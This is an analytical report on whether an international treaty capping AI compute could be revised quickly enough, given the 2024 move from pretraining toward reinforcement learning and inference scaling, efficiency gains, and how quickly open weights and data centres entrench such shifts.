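# Can a Treaty Revise Its AI Compute Caps as Fast as AI Scaling Methods Change?

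## What is being compared and the terms it needs

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use for a defined AI activity. Regulators became interested in computation because, for several years, the amount used to train a model was a fair guide to what the model could do. States could write a cap into a treaty, much as they have done with limits on chemicals and weapons, but they would need a procedure for revising it as AI methods change. Whether that procedure is fast enough depends on how long states take to revise the rule and how long they have before whatever it leaves out becomes too well established to bring under it.

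Under a hypothetical agreement, no developer may use more than 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, but computation after pretraining is unlimited. Pretraining is the first and largest training run. A developer pretrains a model up to the limit, then uses further computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards its better attempts. It also lets the finished model work for much longer on each question. The result is more capable than anything the drafters expected from 10^25 operations. The developer has broken no rule, and inspectors will find its pretraining records in order. This is arbitrage, which means lawfully moving effort from a capped activity to an uncapped one that yields similar capability.

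Developers made this move in 2024, without pressure from a treaty, when they turned to reasoning models. These models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of steps before they answer. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied heavily on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities.

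### The technical terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures how much computation a task used, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware computes. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s together perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, so the same chips reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

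The figures in these examples come from existing law. As Caputo explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Both are thresholds that trigger duties, whereas a cap would forbid developers to use more compute.

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, mostly by predicting what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely. Leading models in early 2025 seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens (small pieces of words) for pretraining. According to Caputo, pretraining suited regulators well for two reasons. Performance improves predictably as compute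 and data grow, so officials could roughly forecast what a planned run would produce. Only a few large companies could afford the scarce chips and energy, so officials could also see who was doing it.

Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. A simple example is fine-tuning on sample conversations, which teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Reinforcement learning is the kind that matters most for a cap. The model writes, say, a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answers with the correct one, and the training makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer needs a lot of computation and problems with checkable answers, but no new supply of text.

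Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, whether for users or to generate data for further training. A reasoning model that produces pages of intermediate steps before giving a proof uses far more inference compute than a model that replies in one line. The amount can vary with the task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of using a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and only the normal amount on a more intuitive one.

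When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used while answering. A pretraining-only cap, which limits pretraining compute but not post-training or inference, would count neither.

Estimates exist of how much pretraining this can replace. Ord draws on earlier work suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 extra orders of magnitude of pretraining, and offers a rule of thumb:

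effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If the developer who stopped at 10^25 FLOP runs its model with a thousand times the usual inference compute, the rule adds 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, and the model performs about as well as one pretrained with 10^27 FLOP. The low estimate of 0.5 gives an equivalent of 10^26.5 FLOP, about thirty times the cap, and the high estimate gives 10^28.

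The rule is rough and dates from February 2025. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the solution, as in mathematics and programming. Many of the techniques then in use reached a plateau, beyond which more inference did not help. But Ord thought the plateaus were moving quickly, and pointed to o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

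Inference can also feed back into training, which makes it harder to say what a cap covers. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other, each using a search through possible moves that ran the model thousands of times. The developers then trained the model to predict what the model and the search had produced together, which made it stronger, and repeated the process. A developer of language models can do something similar by generating many proofs or computer programs, keeping the good ones and training on them. If the developer pretrains a new model on the results, a cap that covers only pretraining would count that run but not the computation used to generate the data.

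### Changing a number and re-scoping

States can revise a cap in two ways, and the comparison depends on distinguishing them. They can change the number, for instance by lowering a pretraining cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. They can also re-scope the cap, which means changing the activities it covers, for instance by including reinforcement learning that nobody previously had to count.

Changing the number in a compute cap is a sensible response to steady gains in training efficiency. When Ord wrote, the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Better algorithms mean that the same 10^25 FLOP produces a better model each year. States can offset this by lowering the cap, without changing the definition of pretraining, the records developers keep or what inspectors check.

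Changing the cap's number is much less effective against a change of method. Ord describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that, with inference scaled up ten-thousandfold, might perform as well as one trained with 10^27. So a developer who complied with the lower cap could still well exceed the capability the old cap was meant to allow. Under the 0.7 rule, states would have to cut the cap about fivefold for every tenfold increase in inference. Each cut would also restrict developers who pretrain ordinary models without using the new method.

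Re-scoping deals with the source of the gain, but negotiators must also agree on a definition of the new activity and a way to measure it. Ord describes a further difficulty with inference. A training threshold separates models that could be dangerous from models that could not, whereas a threshold that included inference during deployment would depend on how people use the model. Inspectors would also have more sites to check, since developers can spread inference across many data centres much more easily than training. A state that accepts a lower pretraining cap might still object strongly to a limit on the services its companies sell.

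Broad wording can blur the distinction. The EU threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo doubts that this captures the real source of a reasoning model's capabilities unless officials stretch the phrase quite far. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so it arguably counts, but the compute used to answer a customer's question is hard to describe as training. If the text is broad enough, officials may be able to re-scope it by reinterpreting it, though in a treaty any state that dislikes the new reading can dispute it.

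The distinction also matters because a treaty may have a separate procedure for each kind of change. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, can use an adjustment to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the adjustment binds them without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which normally binds only the states that ratify it. A record of quick adjustments is therefore weak evidence that a treaty of the same design could have added reinforcement learning to its coverage in time.

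### Revision time and the test

Revision time runs from the first public sign of a shift to the day a revised rule binds in national law. It has four parts:

revision time = noticing + deciding + entry into force + putting the rule into national law

Noticing ends when a state or treaty body is sure enough of the shift to propose a revision. This can take longer than it seems in hindsight. In February 2025, when o1 was already public, Caputo reported that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, but that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. Ord could not yet say whether pretraining had stopped growing or only slowed, or whether the new inference compute would go mainly into deployment or training. A negotiator needs to know where that compute will go before proposing a revision, because that determines which activity the cap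 should be extended to cover.

Deciding is the time from a change's proposal to its adoption, including holding meetings and reaching whatever majority or consensus the treaty requires. Entry into force is the wait from adoption until the change binds states under international law. That wait may be a fixed number of months or depend on how many states ratify. Governments then still have to change their domestic rules, and until they do, a company can usually carry on as before.

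The agreement keeps up if these parts together take less time than it takes to reach entrenchment, counted from the same starting date. Entrenchment is the point after which extending the cap to the new activity costs so much, or meets so much opposition, that it is unlikely to happen or to work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that noticing takes 6 months, deciding 12, entry into force 6 and national law 9. Revision time is then 33 months. If entrenchment takes 24 months, the revision takes effect 9 months too late, and a clause that made decisions binding on the day of adoption would save only 6 months. States could save more by starting some of the work early, for example by drafting domestic rules during the treaty talks.

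A treaty's text often sets minimum periods for some of these steps, but revision takes longer than their total. If a treaty requires states to circulate a proposal six months before a meeting and brings the decision into force six months after it, the official minimum is twelve months. But if the parties meet once a year, a state that misses the deadline for one meeting has to wait for the next. The minimum also assumes that the parties agree at the first attempt. If they do not, the proposal is delayed another year, and where they decide by consensus, a single state can cause that delay repeatedly. The official minimum also leaves out the parts of the revision time that come before the proposal and after entry into force.

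The usual duration, based on how long states have taken in the past, is a better guide than the official minimum. It can overestimate the time needed, because governments sometimes move faster when they are alarmed. The official minimum is still useful as a lower bound, since it shows how quickly a procedure could work if every party wanted the change.

### The position in December 2026

No known international agreement capped AI compute in October 2026, and press accounts of later talks between the United States and China describe none. The two presidents' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

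Little has come of this in public so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still undecided on the day of the meeting, eight weeks after the channel was announced. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site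 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but no report of a result had surfaced by early December.

The United States and China still disagree about compute. On 1 December China's commerce ministry criticised US restrictions on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power abroad (The Business Times, *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). VOA quoted Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

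## How fast the frontier moved from pretraining to reasoning models

Leading developers took two to ten months to move from pretraining to reasoning models, depending on which event marks the end. The count starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. That release was the first clear public sign that a leading company could make its models much more capable using compute that a pretraining-only cap doesn't cover.

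There were hints before then. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites work from 2021 and 2023 on how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute. *o1* (2024), a reference page on the site LifeArchitect, mentions, under a heading about reinforcement learning and extra compute at answering time, a paper that Google DeepMind released with UC Berkeley in August 2024. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, according to *How far can reasoning models scale* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use. These hints were too weak to justify reopening a treaty, because the papers described a trade that developers could make, and outsiders could not know whether any company would spend heavily on it.

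### From the first product to wide adoption

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave officials much more information. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% using the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose the best of 1,000 attempts. The model was the same in all three cases, so the rise from 74% to 93% came from inference compute alone. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", which could have served as a warning to anyone overseeing a pretraining cap.

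An inspector would have learned less from the compute figures. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a new algorithm, not to a large increase in training compute. Even under a cap on total training compute, an inspector might have seen almost no change in September 2024.

Rivals followed quickly. On 20 November the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of its R1 model and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental on 19 December (SiliconANGLE, *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model*, 2024). *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"* (Willison, 2024) described it as Google's first model of the o1 type. A month later, an updated version scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, about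 the same as o1 with one attempt (9to5Google, 2025). In February Google (2025) announced that it would offer the model in its Gemini app.

DeepSeek (2025) released the full R1 on 20 January and claimed that it performed on a par with o1. Independent scores roughly support the claim. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, R1 scores 139 and OpenAI's model of 17 December 2024 scores 141 (Epoch AI, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*). DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially.

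Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scores 141, was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), published on 24 February, describes a single model that can either answer almost at once or think first. Developers can cap its thinking at any length up to 128,000 tokens. A rule that treated "reasoning models" as a separate class of product would have been hard to apply to this one, less than six months after the class appeared.

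OpenAI had announced o3 by January 2025. It released the model four months after the full version of o1, or at about seven months on this count. Elon Musk's xAI had meanwhile introduced Grok 3 Reasoning. On 9 July 2025, xAI stated in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". This appears to be the first such statement from a leading developer.

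| Milestone | Event | Date | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | OpenAI's o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| First rival to claim similar results | DeepSeek's R1 preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| First comparable model that anyone can download | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Adoption by at least four of five leading developers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
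| Reinforcement learning claimed to be at pretraining scale | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 9.9 |

The right milestone depends on what the date is for. A treaty body would struggle to justify a proposal at month 0, because one company's product may lead nowhere. By month 2.3 a rival had apparently reproduced the result, although the evidence was its own scores on two mathematics tests. Month 5.4 is the best date for adoption, based on five companies (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI). Also counting Meta, Mistral or Alibaba could give a later date.

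Taking six months to notice the change, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would therefore have been slow. Before the six months were up, most of the leading developers were already selling or giving away reasoning models, which the cap would not have covered.

### How much compute moved

The date a developer adopted reasoning models does not show how much of its compute had moved from pretraining to reasoning. Companies publish little about this, and most of the figures are outside estimates.

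Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). DeepSeek disclosed more than its rivals, so R1 offers the best view of the move to reasoning models. Epoch estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, around 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model.

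Other reasoning models used far less. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took under 1% as much compute as pretraining its base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the figure was under 0.01%. Both models were first trained on examples written by other reasoning models, which gave them part of the benefit of those models' reinforcement learning. A model's own reinforcement learning compute can therefore understate the compute behind its abilities.

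Growth from this low base was fast. OpenAI showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI takes this to mean compute for reinforcement learning. It reasons that an early version of o1 on the same chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

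A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year. A developer can sustain that rate only while reinforcement learning is a small part of training. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to the whole training run. A second makes the two stages equal and nearly doubles the run, and a third would multiply it by 5.5. At four months a step, the two stages become equal in eight months. Starting from R1's 20%, that would take less than three months.

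Epoch made a similar argument in May 2025. It expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to catch up with that of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Growth would then have to slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. Epoch also thought growth could stall sooner if developers ran short of suitable training problems.

This pattern would be a problem even for a cap on total training compute. In the early months, when capability rose fastest per dollar, reinforcement learning used too little compute to push a developer over the limit. The cap would have begun to restrict reinforcement learning only as it came to use as much compute as pretraining.

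xAI's statement about Grok 4 fits Epoch's forecast, but it is weak evidence for a precise date. The company gave no figure in FLOP. "At pretraining scale" could mean that reinforcement learning used as many operations as pretraining, or only that it ran on a cluster of similar size. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. At the launch, according to R&D World, Musk said that xAI had increased training as a whole by an order of magnitude between the two models. If pretraining had stayed level, that would put reinforcement learning at about nine times pretraining, so the company's statements are hard to reconcile. They do agree that the new stage was no longer a small addition.

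### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Epoch illustrates the drop with a developer who, under the old methods, might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer could get similar performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

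OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a bigger model takes more experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and then released the result.

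These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. An inspector who checked only final runs would have recorded a decline in 2025 while OpenAI's total compute use grew.

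Epoch did not expect the decline to last. In September 2025 it argued that post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no public estimate of its training compute could be found to test the forecast. No reliable 2026 estimate could be found either of how leading developers divide their compute between pretraining and post-training.

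Compute growth may already be shifting again, from reinforcement learning to inference. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published test results to show that developers typically have to multiply reinforcement-learning compute by 10,000 to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by 100. Such increases were feasible while reinforcement learning used very little compute, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Further gains would then come mainly from letting models reason for longer when they are used. If he is right, a treaty that added reinforcement learning to its scope after Grok 4 would have done so just as the fastest growth in reinforcement learning was ending.

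There is little evidence that another method is taking over. Along with Grok 4, xAI introduced Grok 4 Heavy, a version that works on several hypotheses in parallel. It is an early commercial product similar to systems built from large groups of agents. Such systems use inference compute, so a treaty clause covering inference would apply to them. Continual learning, in which a model keeps training while people use it, would be harder for a treaty to handle because it would blur the line between training and inference. There is no dated record of its adoption comparable to the one for reasoning models.

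### Efficiency gains call for a new number

Better algorithms also weaken a compute cap, even when the scaling method stays the same. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

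The time in which a fixed cap loses one order of magnitude of protection follows from the annual rate:

months to lose one order of magnitude = 12 ÷ log₁₀(annual efficiency factor)

If compute efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap becomes ten times looser in effect in about 25 months. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, that takes a little under 7 months. If states leave a cap of 10^25 FLOP unchanged for two years, a developer at the limit can then build what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set at the slower rate of progress, or 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the faster rate.

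States that met once a year could keep up with the slow rate by cutting the cap to a third at each meeting. At the fast rate, they would have to divide it by 60 each time, and the cap would still become looser in effect by almost two orders of magnitude between meetings. A formula that lowered the cap automatically would work at either rate, provided the parties could agree on which rate to use. That would probably be the hard part of the negotiation, because the estimates differ twenty-fold.

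Lowering a compute cap works only where inspectors can see the training. Barnett notes that efficiency gains let small, unmonitored clusters train dangerous models. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller clusters too. If a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Efficiency gains and changes of method are harder to separate than a treaty would need. Barnett places inference scaling on a spectrum between ordinary algorithmic progress and a completely new paradigm. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, treats the arrival of reasoning models as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on certain tests, so it looks like an unusually large efficiency gain. States could offset that step by dividing the cap by ten, but the cap would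 still not cover the gains developers went on to make by scaling up reinforcement learning and inference. A high estimate of annual efficiency gains may also include some of the benefit of reasoning methods. If so, a treaty that lowered its cap at that rate and also extended its scope would correct for the same gain twice.

### Replacement or addition

Analysts disagree about whether reasoning methods replaced the scaling of pretraining or added to it.

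The case for replacement rests on disappointing results from larger models. Developers increased pretraining compute about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. In early 2025, Ord described the slowdown that followed and suggested that companies were running out of high-quality text. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then reversed the growth in pretraining compute.

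On the other reading, pretraining still worked but was poor value for a time. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tested this with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Because the models came out so close together, differences between them should mostly reflect compute, not better algorithms. A trend fitted to their scores predicted how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from ten times the pretraining compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction. On this account, developers had kept their models small because other stages of training offered more improvement for less money.

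The second reading fits the record through the end of 2025 somewhat better. It explains why OpenAI shrank its training run while its total compute spending rose, without assuming that pretraining had stopped working. xAI also claimed to have scaled pretraining to unprecedented levels for Grok 3 in the same months that others were said to be giving up on it. But the Llama comparison uses one company's models to predict another's, and Epoch's expectation of renewed growth is still a forecast.

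If additional pretraining no longer improves models, a treaty that caps only pretraining restricts an activity that developers no longer want to expand, and states could move the limit elsewhere. If it still helps, the cap still limits capability, and states would need to keep it while also covering the new activities. Reasoning models have so far started from a pretrained model, which is another reason to keep the cap.

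### What one shift can support

The 2024 shift to reasoning models took a few months, which shows that developers can adopt a new method that quickly. A treaty revision clause that needs several years would have been too slow to keep up with it.

A single shift is very poor evidence of how often such shifts come. If they arrive at random with a constant average frequency, and exactly one arrived in the seven years from 2020 to 2026, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average gap between shifts runs from about 15 months to more than 250 years. Even that range assumes agreement on what counts as a shift, and the dispute over whether reasoning methods were a new paradigm or a large algorithmic improvement suggests there is none. A treaty's drafters should not choose a review period of, say, five years on the theory that a paradigm lasts that long.

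AI systems that help with research could shorten the next interval. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A pretraining-only cap would permit all of that inference, and inspectors would have no reason to count it. Restrictions on human researchers would also do much less to slow the progress.

There are practical limits on how much time this would save. Epoch attributes OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-5 to running experiments and preparing training data. A system that proposes ideas ten times faster does not make an experiment finish ten times sooner, although it may choose better experiments and need fewer of them. How far these effects offset each other is unknown. In 2024, developers found an alternative to scaling up pretraining even though no law limited it. A binding treaty cap would give them a stronger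 reason to look for another.

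## When a shift to uncapped compute becomes hard to reverse

How quickly states need to revise a compute cap depends on how much capability developers can gain outside it and how soon companies and governments come to rely on that gain. A late revision does limited harm if inference can replace only a little pretraining, but if the gains keep growing, each month of delay does more harm and gives more people a reason to oppose the revision.

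### Two routes around a pretraining cap

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two uses of extra inference compute. On the deployment route, the developer lets a finished model work longer on each user's question. On the data-generation route, the developer uses the model's longer and better answers to train a stronger model.

The deployment route costs little for a few questions and a great deal for many. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough formula that leaves out constant factors:

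total compute ≈ N × D + post-training compute + d × N × I

The essay's figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are 10^12 weights, 10^13 tokens of training data and 10^3 tokens per answer. With these figures, answering ten billion questions takes as much compute as pretraining. If every answer is a hundred times longer, a hundred million questions are enough. But a developer with one important question could use trillions of tokens to answer it before total compute rose appreciably.

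A pretraining cap would therefore fail first for rare, high-value tasks. Ord mentions someone seeking information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, who wants only a few excellent answers and has no customers to serve. Ordinary commercial use would change more slowly, because a developer who uses a hundred times as much inference compute on each task can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips.

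The data-generation route can build on itself, because the developer can start again from the improved model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days, with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. With its search switched off, it still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, because training had moved much of the benefit of the extra inference into the model itself.

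A cap that covers only pretraining could miss this route. DeepMind kept training the existing model in each round instead of starting with a new one. If a language-model developer did the same, every round after the first pretraining run would be post-training, which the cap doesn't cover.

Ord leaves open whether the method works for language models. Its gains might stop early, or it might need a larger model at each step or years of engineering. In October 2025 he wrote that no lab had yet visibly succeeded with it, though reports suggested that OpenAI may have trained o3 on output from o1. A large amount of post-training also doesn't guarantee a large gain. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP and thinks the model improved little as a result.

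### How far inference can replace training

Ruiloba Portilla tested the deployment route in August 2026 using public data. He matched scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The scores came from GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped them by training compute and by the number of tokens the model had used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

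He estimated the trade-off between training and inference compute from the number of tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. That agrees with Ord's 0.7 rule, which implies 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But the two token counts differ only about 14-fold, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude.

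Even the lower figure may overstate the compute needed, because it measures tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. Under the standard scaling that Ord describes, it would have about a third as many weights, so producing 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. Getting around a cap would then take less compute than Ruiloba Portilla's headline number implies.

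He also found that using more tokens could make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores levelled off past some number of tokens, though that number generally grew over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results needed both more training compute and more tokens.

How much a model gains from extra tokens varies a lot by task. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla interprets these results to mean that small models make up ground mainly on easier tasks.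 If so, a training cap would be more effective against the hardest uses, though two models are limited evidence.

A year before o1, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found a wider range of exchange rates across five techniques, including searching through possible moves in a game and sampling many answers to the same question.

| Kind of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training compute saved (orders of magnitude) |
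|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

In the last case, the developer generates a huge number of attempts and keeps one that passes an automatic check. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer who used 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute could match a model pretrained with 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. They doubted that it would work for many economically important tasks, but thought it might for a few.

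Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated sampling, so it can't rule out the largest savings in the table. Public results are also sparse once divided by training compute, tokens and release date, and the training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate. The data show an exchange rate at only one point in time, so they can't show whether it is shifting in developers' favour.

Both analyses still suggest that the deployment route has a limit. Villalobos and Atkinson found that, for programs that play the board game Hex, the trade-off between training and deployment compute disappeared as the programs approached perfect play. They also expected that combining techniques would save no more than two or three orders of magnitude of compute, because techniques that work in similar ways overlap. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes a useful range for the trade-off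 that often spans a few orders of magnitude.

A few orders of magnitude can still be enough to make a cap ineffective. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because R1 also benefited from reinforcement learning.

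Much less is known about the data-generation route. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether developers were using it, but he found that the conditions for it were in place. Models were getting about 42% smaller each year relative to their training compute, and small models produce data cheaply. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index was falling by a median of 73-fold a year, though the estimate dropped to 27-fold when he weighted the trends by their precision and excluded one that o1 had distorted.

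Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that costs fall more slowly, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, models needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on the mathematics test FrontierMath in April 2025, and 5 million in December. Prices per token had risen, so the cost fell only about threefold. At the tenfold rate, training data that costs $10 million to generate would cost $100,000 two years later. Developers would then need far less compute to generate it, so inspectors would find the work harder to notice.

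### Signs that a shift has become entrenched

A shift to uncapped compute can become entrenched in released model weights, data centres, revenue and jobs, the relative position of states, and inspection systems. These formed at different speeds after September 2024, and a later rule could undo some more easily than others.

Once a model's weights are released, no later rule can recall them. DeepSeek published R1's weights a little over four months after the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If revising the caps took 33 months, as in the earlier invented example, and the lag stayed at four months, anyone could download models about as good as the best closed ones from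 month 29 by the time the revision was done. States could still cap future training runs, including those that start from released weights. They could also watch for large-scale use, which needs many chips, but a small group running a downloaded model on its own hardware would be much harder to find.

Data centres took longer to adapt than model releases did. Futurum (2026), an analyst firm, estimates that inference made up 26% of spending on AI platform infrastructure in 2022, equalled training in 2024 and overtook it in 2025. Bank of America expects inference to grow from roughly half of AI data-centre spending in 2025 to 75% in 2030, according to *Nvidia's next AI chip may move beyond the all-purpose GPU* (Jacobs, 2026). Reasoning models can't explain the whole change, because ordinary chatbots also use inference and its share of spending was rising before o1.

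Most of the buildings and chips are new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, so at least two-thirds of what it had at the end of 2025 was added after o1's release. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

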